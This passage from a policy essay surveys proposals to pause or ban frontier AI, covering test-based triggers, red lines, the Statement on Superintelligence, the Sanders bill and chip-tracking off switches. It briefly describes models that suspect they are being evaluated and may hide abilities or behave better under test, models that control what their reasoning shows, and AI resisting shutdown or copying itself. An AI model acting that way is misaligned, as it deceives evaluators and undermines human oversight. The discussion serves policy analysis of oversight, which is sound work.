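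The effect of a shared trigger would depend largely on its wording. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. If a shared trigger had been in force then, OpenAI's competitors would have needed to know whether "cannot rule out" counted as a failed test. If it did, they would have had to stop work on similar models, though the same finding led OpenAI to pause only some of its own work on Astra.

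### The 2023 letter and the case for a conditional pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published the open letter that brought pausing to wide public attention. It asked developers to stop training models larger than GPT-4 for six months, beginning at once rather than after a trigger such as a failed test. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), regulators could measure a model's power by the compute used to train it. Other AI research could continue, and existing products could stay on the market.

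The institute hoped that the few companies able to train such models would use the time to agree on how to proceed safely, though it expected this to take longer than six months. It cited the precedent of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists worked out rules for safely resuming recombinant DNA experiments they had halted because of possible hazards.

More than 30,000 people signed the pause letter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), but the companies did not stop. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected them to, and that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". The institute could cite some political movement, including hearings in the US Congress and a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law.

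Later in 2023 Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued for a conditional pause instead. Regulators would set a risk threshold and use fairly standard tests to measure whether a model had reached it, leaving some margin for error. A developer whose model reached the threshold would have to stop making it more capable until there was enough evidence that the danger would not arise. For example, regulators might test whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help, and begin the pause once it could do 80% of the necessary tasks with 80% reliability.

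Shah saw several advantages in waiting for the trigger. Safety researchers would have more powerful models to study when the pause began. Clearer evidence of danger would make people more willing to pause, so the pause might last longer. In the meantime, society would learn from using these models, since some kinds of misuse are hard to predict. He also expected much less opposition, because no one would have to give up what they were already doing.

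He accepted that an unconditional pause would be easier to explain, harder to game and less likely to begin too late, but thought a cautious trigger could make the risk of starting late tiny. His argument also depended on what he considered politically possible. He tentatively thought the best outcomes included a complete ban on progress towards AGI, combined with one tightly monitored government project to build it safely, but he set this aside as unrealistic.

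A supporter of an early moratorium replied that treaties take years to negotiate, so governments that wait for clear evidence before they start will finish too late. The supporter did not object to a conditional pause, but wanted preparations to begin immediately. Any trigger requires such preparation, because nobody can make a developer stop if no law or inspectorate exists when its model fails the test.

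Nora Belrose argued in the same debate that a pause would increase the risk of catastrophe, partly because it would hinder safety research. Researchers learn to control a model by testing it, correcting what goes wrong and testing again. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have confined them to models that Belrose thought they could already control fairly well. She pointed out that safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and she thought the theories they developed then had done very little good.

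A pause that begins with a failed test partly avoids this problem, because researchers would have the failed model to study. Alaga and Schuett think this may be one of the main benefits of their scheme, since much of the earlier safety research was theoretical or used toy models.

### The racing and overhang objections

The *racing objection* is that developers who do not join a pause will keep improving their models while the others wait, and can recruit researchers who do not want to stop. They are also likely to be less careful than those who agreed to pause. As they catch up, governments that paused come under pressure to let their own companies resume, whether or not anyone has made AI safer in the meantime. The race then continues with the cautious developers in a worse position.

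Belrose thought this would happen because she did not expect governments to agree on a worldwide pause. She would not have welcomed one either, since she feared that the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to a permanent global tyranny.

The Future of Life Institute replied in 2023 that a six-month pause was too short for others to catch up. Alaga and Schuett also expected pauses to be too short to help Chinese companies much. They added that American export controls limited those companies' supply of advanced chips, and that fear of the Communist Party's reaction discouraged them from building frontier language models.

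These replies are weaker now that Chinese models are closing the gap and AI is improving faster. In its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. (METR measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and most of the tasks involve software.) At that rate, a competitor who ignored a six-month pause could more than triple the length of tasks its models can complete before the others resumed.

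A shared trigger removes the objection for the companies that accept it, because they all stop together. It does not help against a company that stays out, and the leaders can safely pause only for as long as that company would need to catch up. If it is four months behind and keeps up its pace, a five-month pause puts it in front.

The *overhang objection* applies even if everyone joins. Suppose a rule forbids training runs above a certain size. Models stay at the permitted level, but chips and training methods keep improving, so the most powerful model someone could build without the rule becomes steadily more capable. When the pause ends, developers can use all the accumulated improvements at once. AI then advances in one large jump, and safety researchers never get to study the models that would have come in between.

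Belrose calculated how large the jump from better chips could be. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum of money could buy doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, a ten-year pause would allow four doublings, so the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power at the end. A twenty-year pause would allow eight doublings, and the same money would buy 256 times as much.

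The same calculation gives only about 15% for a six-month pause, so the chip overhang is mainly an argument against long pauses. Better training methods and new data centres built during the pause could add more.

A pause could also cover chip development and research into new methods. Belrose doubted that governments would include chips, which have many other uses. Shah thought such a ban would be a lot easier than letting chips and methods improve and then policing the growing number of people able to build dangerous AI. Alaga and Schuett agree that a pause must slow research as well as the release of models.

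Governments could also lift the limits gradually. Belrose expected this to be difficult, because pressure to end the pause quickly would grow as countries outside it caught up. In that case, competition with those countries would make the jump larger.

Shah took both objections seriously but thought they mattered less for a conditional pause. He expected such a pause to be temporary, to be easier to enforce because it would have broader support, and to begin when AI was improving more slowly. METR's measurements show no sign of this slowdown.

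### Red lines for every country

An agreement between governments could reach companies that would not join a voluntary scheme. In 2024, leading scientists from China and other countries agreed on a list of red lines at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They wanted to restrict, among other things, AI that can copy or develop itself without human oversight.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which scientists issued in Beijing, places the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. They could do this with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Coordinated pausing would let developers continue unless their systems fail a test, so a developer with inconclusive results could continue under that scheme but would not meet the statement's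 standard.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* began in September 2025, during the annual session of the United Nations General Assembly. Its organisers, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. Supporters included both those who wanted to stop frontier AI, such as PauseAI, and those building it, such as the Chinese developer Z.ai, OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security.

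The organisers do not insist on any particular red line, but they offer ten examples. Six concern how people use AI:

- giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons
- using weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- mass surveillance and social scoring
- deceiving people into thinking that an AI system is human
- producing child sexual abuse material or manipulating children
- manipulating large populations with AI that is more persuasive than human experts

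The other four concern what an AI system can do:

- attack critical infrastructure, if a developer releases it without controls
- help someone develop weapons of mass destruction
- copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation
- resist immediate shutdown when people have lost meaningful control of it

Governments could adopt most of these rules without slowing frontier development, which may help explain why such different people signed. Only the last two would restrict what developers may build, rather than how anyone may release or use it. The rule on self-improvement also leaves a large gap. When a company uses AI to help build its next model, its managers have normally approved the work, so they could argue that they gave the required authorisation. Halt advocates who fear recursive self-improvement would want a stricter rule.

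The organisers point out that rival states have agreed on prohibitions before. Governments negotiated the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the ban on biological weapons during the Cold War. Under the ban on chemical weapons, inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes. But inspectors can discover many of an AI model's abilities only by testing it, whereas they can weigh a chemical stockpile.

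### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The organisers had hoped states would endorse some initial red lines at an AI summit in India in February 2026 and define them more clearly at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. A General Assembly resolution or a statement by a group of ministers would follow by the end of the year and open the way to treaty negotiations. In the first six months, they held six workshops in five countries. The same dangers came up at each one, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

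In September 2026 the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published. Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories wanted mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This shared trigger would lead to a meeting, not a halt.

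Aguirre (2026), in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement*, welcomed world leaders' calls at the UN that month for pacing and coordination, but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said the Department of Justice would watch AI closely.

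Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, repeated the position at the Security Council. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, he saw no grounds for pausing development or restricting it through new international institutions, and thought countries should make their own rules. A better test is unlikely to persuade an administration that objects to international control in principle.

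Some of the companies that such control would restrict were asking for it. Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went to the UN that week to ask for oversight, according to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026). ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) described the heads of major AI companies as pleading with the organisation to set controls. But the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). In September, Trump brought several executives together to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation.

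China was not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). It might still reject a particular red line or refuse to let foreign inspectors test its models.

On 9 November a smaller group of governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris, usually known as the Paris Call. They promised to work on a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. The companies also promised to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). But the signatories did not specify what should trigger a shutdown.

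In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) noted that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and reported CeSIA's criticism that it lacks enforcement power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google, Meta, China and the United States did not. The Government of the Netherlands lists nine governments as signatories, including Britain and Japan, while Stanciuc counted six.

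Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states needed common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of evaluating and verifying its risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Governments had still not agreed on how to measure those risks, and the deadline in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* was five weeks away.

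### When a test gives the wrong answer

Testing has become harder as models have improved. A test is useful as a trigger only if safe and dangerous models get different results. Once nearly every new model passes, the test is *saturated* and no longer shows which models are dangerous, as Anthropic found with its quick tests of biological knowledge.

Harder tests can restore the difference for a while, but they take longer to design and run. METR found in November 2026 that public models could complete tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. To set a threshold well above that, a tester would need tasks that take experts several days, and might have to pay people to attempt them for comparison. The length of task that models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months, so the new test could soon be out of date too.

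Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, reported on this in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. When it tested whether an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 would behave as intended, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in such a test. A model that suspects a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide an ability that would trigger a pause. The finding does not show that the model did either, but it makes good test results harder to trust.

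Testers can sometimes check by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The institute found that this is becoming less reliable, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Alaga and Schuett proposed private test questions and partly secret methods to stop companies from training their models to pass. These precautions would be less effective against a model that can tell it is being tested even when the test is unfamiliar.

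Halt advocates fear that the trigger will come too late, and the July 2026 break-in supports that fear. It began during a test, and OpenAI had rated one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, a level below the threshold at which it had promised to halt. Alaga and Schuett acknowledged in 2023 that some tests can be extremely dangerous, because the tester tries to bring out the behaviour that people fear. They also accepted that by the time a model fails a test, it might already be too dangerous for a pause in its training to be enough.

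Opponents of a halt worry about false alarms. Since the 2023 letter, developers have trained many models more capable than GPT-4, and none has caused a catastrophe on the scale the letter's supporters feared. An opponent could reasonably conclude that a pause at that point would have delayed useful products with no benefit. Supporters could answer that they wanted time to prepare, and that the break-in showed how unprepared a leading company still was three years later. A false alarm would be especially disruptive under a shared trigger, since one auditor's mistake could stop every company in the scheme. Alaga and Schuett also warn that people may ignore a later, justified alarm.

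With a given test, a lower threshold catches more dangerous models but also stops more safe ones, so neither side can reduce the error it fears without increasing the error the other side fears. A two-stage trigger would make the choice easier. At a low threshold, outside testers would examine the model, or governments would meet, as the leaders proposed in September. Work would stop only at a higher threshold. Opponents could tolerate more false alarms at the first stage because each would cause little disruption. Halt advocates would still have to believe that there would be time to act before a model passed from the first threshold to the second.

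## A ban that lasts until safety is shown

Under a failed-test trigger, developers may continue until someone finds a danger. Some halt advocates instead want work on superintelligence to stop first and resume only when there is evidence that it is safe.

The difference between such a ban and a failed-test rule matters most when the evidence is unclear, as Anthropic's was on biological weapons in 2025. Unclear results would let a developer continue under a failed-test rule but would keep a ban in place. The condition for lifting the ban therefore determines who has the burden of proof.

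### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known proposal of this kind is the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, which Hardin quotes in full. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that should stay in place until two conditions hold. The public must strongly support going ahead, and there must be a broad consensus among scientists that the work "will be done safely and controllably".

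More than 30,000 people signed within days, according to Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an article that calls the proposed ban futile and potentially dangerous. Besides Hinton, Bengio and Bannon, the signatories included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former US national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook.

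The sentence is short so that many people will sign it. According to the introductory note reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, the aim was to make widely known how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. The note describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but the Statement does not specify who would impose the ban, how they would enforce it, or who would decide that the conditions had been met.

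Its wording suits even strict halt advocates. Signatories agree that the ban should not end before the two conditions hold, but they do not promise to end it afterwards. Someone who thinks nobody should ever build superintelligence, or that the conditions are impossible to meet, can therefore sign without conceding anything. The scientists must also agree that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, not just that it could be. They might accept a safety method in theory and still distrust the company or government that planned to use it.

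People who expect development to resume could sign because the Statement allows the ban to end. The introductory note also says that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, and the ban would not cover those tools. An executive who sells medical software, or even chatbots, could support the ban without giving up a product.

The two conditions also appeal to people with different worries. Hardin lists concerns ranging from unemployment and lost freedoms to human extinction. A proof that superintelligence would obey its owners might reassure a signatory who fears extinction, but not one who fears losing a job to it. The requirement for public support gives the second signatory a say. One signatory explained in *The perpetual technological cage* that without a global consensus everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits, a complaint about fairness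 that no safety test could resolve.

### PauseAI and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

PauseAI's proposal also combines a technical condition with a democratic one, but its pause begins much earlier, at about the level of GPT-4. That pause would have blocked many models that people now use every day, whereas the Statement would let companies keep improving their models until they approached superintelligence.

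PauseAI also says who would decide. Its proposed agency would rule on each training run, so development could restart one model at a time, and the agency would have to answer for each approval. The Statement seems to describe a single worldwide agreement to go ahead.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a broader text on keeping humans in charge of AI, followed in March 2026. It has an unusual mixture of backers. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, and the Congress of Christian Leaders endorsed it, as did the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Progressive Democrats of America, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute.

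These groups do not all want the same law. The Alliance for Secure AI endorsed the declaration but did not support the ban that Senator Sanders introduced six months later. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the Alliance's head, Brendan Steinhauser, credited Sanders with taking superintelligence seriously and called for "a more measured approach".

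### The Sanders bill

In March 2026 Sanders proposed a moratorium on building new AI data centres. The text of that bill, in Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium*, quotes both of the Statement's release conditions as evidence of what leading scientists want. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Casar introduced on 23 September, omits both conditions and has two separate halts that end in different ways.

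The ban on superintelligence would be permanent unless Congress passed a new act to lift it, but the pause on other advanced AI would be temporary. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would start at once and cover systems that take 10^25 or more operations to train, the same threshold PauseAI uses. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call, companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

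| Proposal | What stops | What would restart it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Not stated |
| PauseAI | General models above roughly GPT-4's level | A safe method and democratic control | An international agency |
| Sanders bill, ban | Superintelligence and systems with certain warning signs | A new law | Congress |
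| Sanders bill, pause | Systems that take 10^25 or more operations to train | A staffed department with clear rules | The department |

A president who wanted AI to advance could end the pause early by filling the department quickly and having it write lenient rules, while one who wanted to hold AI back could make the pause last for years by leaving posts empty. Both advocates and opponents of a halt have reason to dislike making the end of the pause depend so heavily on who wins the next election.

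The department would have cabinet rank and an expert advisory board. The summary by Sanders and Casar says it would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise both the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) says the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

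Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much milder rules. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In November, Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a smaller version, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. The bill would restrict one way of reaching superintelligence and could leave out the new department.

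Several employees of AI companies endorsed the September bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, expects the present course to end in catastrophe. Scholz said a ban on developing superintelligence would be a good change "for the foreseeable future", a shorter period than the one proposed in the bill.

### Where superintelligence begins

A law needs a definition that a court can apply, and the sponsors' definition of the AI they want to ban seems to have changed. Their summary of 3 September included AI that merely matches human performance, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Press reports of the bill introduced three weeks later mention only AI that exceeds human performance. Stan describes a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks.

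Even the later wording leaves much undefined. If a regulator drew up a list of 100 tasks, a model might beat the average person at 80 of them and the best human expert at only 30, so its legality would depend on which human the regulator chose for comparison. It would also depend on the list, since more mathematics and less plumbing would make the same model look more capable. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thinks the bill is naive about how hard such abilities are to measure. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also worries that authoritarians could manipulate the rules.

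Another part of the bill could apply much sooner. It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. The six listed traits include helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, a system's ability to modify its own functions, and its capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Using such a system only inside the company would also count as deployment.

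Del Schlangen argues in Reason that this would outlaw leading models already in use. The sponsors say in their own press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. People could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but as Schlangen points out, the word "automate" has no such qualification.

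This is a good objection to the drafting, though it will not trouble every supporter. PauseAI wanted development to stop at GPT-4, so it would consider a law that covered the models of 2026 late. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, which could still be true because smaller and more specialised systems might have none of the traits. But someone who supports a ban on superintelligence because it seems to leave today's products alone would get a very different law from the one they expected.

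Other definitions have the same problem. S. 2938, an earlier Senate bill, describes artificial superintelligence in terms of long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance, according to Congress Docket. It sets the threshold for "advanced" AI at 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders bill. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition for Congress to approve, which would help the law keep up with the technology but would also give the industry a new proposal to lobby against every few years.

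Max Tegmark would avoid the problem by regulating harms. He debated the Statement with Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan (Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball debate ban superintelligence*). According to a summary, Metaverse Imagen's *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, Tegmark's safety standards would not need to define superintelligence. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cause particular harms, such as teaching terrorists dangerous skills. This is easier to write into law and resembles how regulators treat other industries. It works less well for the risk of losing control of an AI, because the regulator would have to predict what a system far more capable than its testers might do.

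### Safety research during a ban

Belrose opposed the 2023 pause, arguing that researchers learn to control AI by working on capable models. This objection is weaker against the Statement, which would ban only superintelligence. Researchers could still study every weaker system, including ones much more powerful than today's.

The Sanders bill would restrict safety researchers more. A laboratory that wants to know why models deceive people needs a model that does so, and possessing one could be a crime. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so presumably someone could legally handle such models, at least for long enough to fix them. A clear exemption for research would help, but it would also give companies a reason to label their ordinary work as safety research, including the development of new frontier models.

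The argument is harder to make if researchers cannot learn enough from weaker systems. An opponent of a halt could then say that the ban prevents the only experiments that could justify lifting it. Yudkowsky starts from much the same premise but concludes that a ban must prevent those experiments.

### A ban in one country

Marcus thinks the United States may need a temporary pause, perhaps for years, and he has called for a federal AI agency since 2023. But he opposes the Sanders bill because he thinks a permanent ban by one country on all research into superhuman AI is too broad and would be sure to leave the United States behind.

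The bill tries to address other countries through diplomacy and export controls. The department would work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without such an agreement. Sanders responded to the concern about China by pointing out that Ronald Reagan, whom he called an "arch-conservative", had negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and he told Cappelletti that "we can do that again now".

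The precedent supports a treaty more than it supports the bill's order of events. The United States destroyed its missiles only after Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed that both countries would do so. The Sanders bill would pause American development immediately and leave the agreement for later. This could still help, since China could hardly accuse a country that had already stopped of using talks to get ahead. But China would also have less to gain from a deal, because the United States would already have made its main concession.

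Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was far ahead of China. If he is right about the lead, a short pause would be less dangerous than his administration suggests, though a permanent ban would eventually erase any lead.

This objection does not apply to the Statement, because the Statement names no country. People who want the United States to stop alone and set an example can sign it, and so can people who want nobody to stop until China agrees.

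### What proof would be enough

Nobody has said what evidence would satisfy the Statement's scientific condition. If Ball is right to doubt that anyone can prove superintelligence safe before building it, a ban meant to be conditional will either last forever or need the official project he fears.

Engineers can show that some things are safe before they build them. A nuclear regulator can examine a reactor's design and calculate how the reactor would behave in an accident. But the regulator relies on well-understood physics and decades of experience with other reactors, and AI developers have no comparable theory of how a trained model will behave. Medicines are a less helpful comparison because a company can test a new drug on a few dozen volunteers without endangering anyone else, while the people who most fear superintelligence do not believe that a small trial of it is possible.

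Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute offers a partial answer with a different release condition. In the passage that Marcus quotes, he would let work continue on narrow tools, and on systems well below the frontier in software development, cybersecurity and autonomy. To get permission for more capable systems, developers would have to show, "with high assurance to a capable independent authority", that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient.

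This wording has an advantage over the Statement's because an independent authority can give a decision on a particular day and a court can review it, whereas no particular body declares a scientific consensus. Developers could also make their case for the next system without first proving that every later one would be safe. Marcus likes the proposal because it sets a high standard that companies would have an incentive to meet. A permanent ban gives them no such incentive, since even a perfect safety method would not make superintelligence legal.

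Aguirre's version still does not define "high assurance". One regulator might want the chance of catastrophe below one in a million, while another might accept one in a hundred if the benefits were large enough. Developers would also need a way to estimate such small probabilities, and critics would want reasons to believe the estimate. The passage does not mention public support, so the authority could approve a system most people did not want.

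Public support is no easier to measure than scientific agreement. Poll results depend on how the questions are worded, and a poll or election in one country doesn't show what people in other countries want. A referendum would be clearer, but few governments would let foreign voters decide what domestic companies may build.

These gaps made the Statement easier to sign. Suppose that in 2035 a company presents a method that has kept increasingly capable models under control for five years, and 80% of AI researchers find it convincing. A signatory who had always expected development to resume could call this a broad consensus. A strict halt advocate could answer that one researcher in five still expected a disaster, and that nobody would board an aeroplane if one engineer in five expected it to crash. Both would be reading the sentence honestly, and by then the companies might have hundreds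 of billions of dollars that depended on which reading was accepted.

The supporters could settle some of this now by choosing the experts, the share of them who must agree, and the vote that counts as public support. But requiring 95% of the experts to agree would look like a permanent ban to many who hope to resume development, and requiring 60% would be far too low for someone who thinks a mistake would kill everyone.

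## Building the means to halt AI through control of computing power

A government that decided to halt frontier AI today would struggle to do so. It could order companies on its own territory to stop, but it would not know where all the world's AI chips are and could not check whether a rival had stopped too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants governments to build these abilities now, as an off switch.

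### The off switch and its alternatives

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes an off switch for AI with several settings. A low setting might shut down one AI system that had escaped its developer. The highest would stop frontier development everywhere, for months at first and then possibly for decades. An early version of the switch might work only in the United States.

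Barnett and Scher think the world will probably need the highest setting. Most governments disagree, so the two mainly ask them to keep the option open. Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, made the same request to Canadian members of parliament. He conceded that the name "off switch" was a problem, because building one "doesn't mean it would shut down all AI development", according to openparliament.ca. It would let politicians restrict the most powerful general systems if they ever wanted to, though Bourgon said there was certainly no political will for that yet.

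Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three other ways the world could respond to advanced AI. They rate each on four dangers, including *lock-in*, a lasting harmful order such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| Response | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Countries jointly build the means to stop, and eventually use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
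| US national project | The American government races to superintelligence and tries to control everyone else's AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Governments leave most decisions to the companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Rival states keep AI weak by threatening to wreck each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements by people who expect superintelligence to escape human control by default. But even without the column on loss of control, the off switch is rated safer than the light-touch approach because it scores better on misuse and war. The ratings leave out two drawbacks that Barnett and Scher acknowledge separately. A halt would be difficult to carry out, and it would delay AI's benefits, which is what many halt opponents object to most.

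Someone who opposes a halt might still want some of the means to halt AI. MIRI's *Summary* of the four scenarios points out that the monitoring needed for a halt would also help governments deal with terrorism and international instability. A July 2026 letter from employees showed that some of the people who build frontier AI want a similar ability to halt development.

### From the chip factory to the data centre

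MIRI would build the switch mainly around computing power. Anyone can copy software, but making a leading AI chip takes equipment that very few companies can supply. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that goes with them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre, and could stop production if tracking failed.

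PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* notes that ASML's chipmaking machines have remote kill switches, mainly in case of an invasion of Taiwan, and suggests that in some ways the button already exists. But switching off the machines would only stop new chips from being made, and the millions already in data centres would keep working.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, propose a moratorium on chip production as a standalone plan. Chip factories are large, expensive and fragile, so rival states could confirm from satellite images and electricity use that the factories had closed. They expected the world's AI compute to grow a hundredfold by 2030, so most of the chips a dangerous project might need did not yet exist in 2025. The plan becomes less useful every year the factories keep running.

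Chips that companies have already sold are harder to control. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It had matched only about 15% of the total to particular buildings, though it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace much of the remainder but might leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Smuggling makes the problem worse, and Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

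A trusted server can help locate a chip by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres of cable away. According to CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety laws, working prototypes already run on Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reported that Alphabet already tracks its own AI chips in a similar way. These methods rely largely on software, which is quick to add but easier to tamper with than a purpose-built part of the chip.

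The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would require a way to check where exported AI chips are. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that it could comply, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November negotiators were considering whether to include the bill in the annual defence bill.

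People can support the Act without fearing superintelligence. Writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) backs location checks in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* because the United States does not know where its most important chips end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) presents export controls as a chance to test methods that a later international agreement on AI could use. But China might be less willing to accept methods that the United States had developed to deny it chips.

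The Act would provide only a small part of an off switch. It covers exported chips, but most AI chips are in American data centres, as Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft avoids compulsory kill switches and bars any feature that could disable a chip without due process. In 2025 Foster had wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting, according to Reuters. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that on-site inspections are only one of several ways to comply, and that the bill calls for "periodic" visits rather than surprise ones. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the chips. The agency that enforces export controls also has so few resources that stopping smugglers has been almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Chip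 location verification is the new export control battleground*.

Inspectors would also have to find undeclared data centres. Ten thousand H100s use about 10 megawatts, and their cooling towers look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before any other part of the system. They cannot rule out that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips would go undetected if its owner were actively hiding it.

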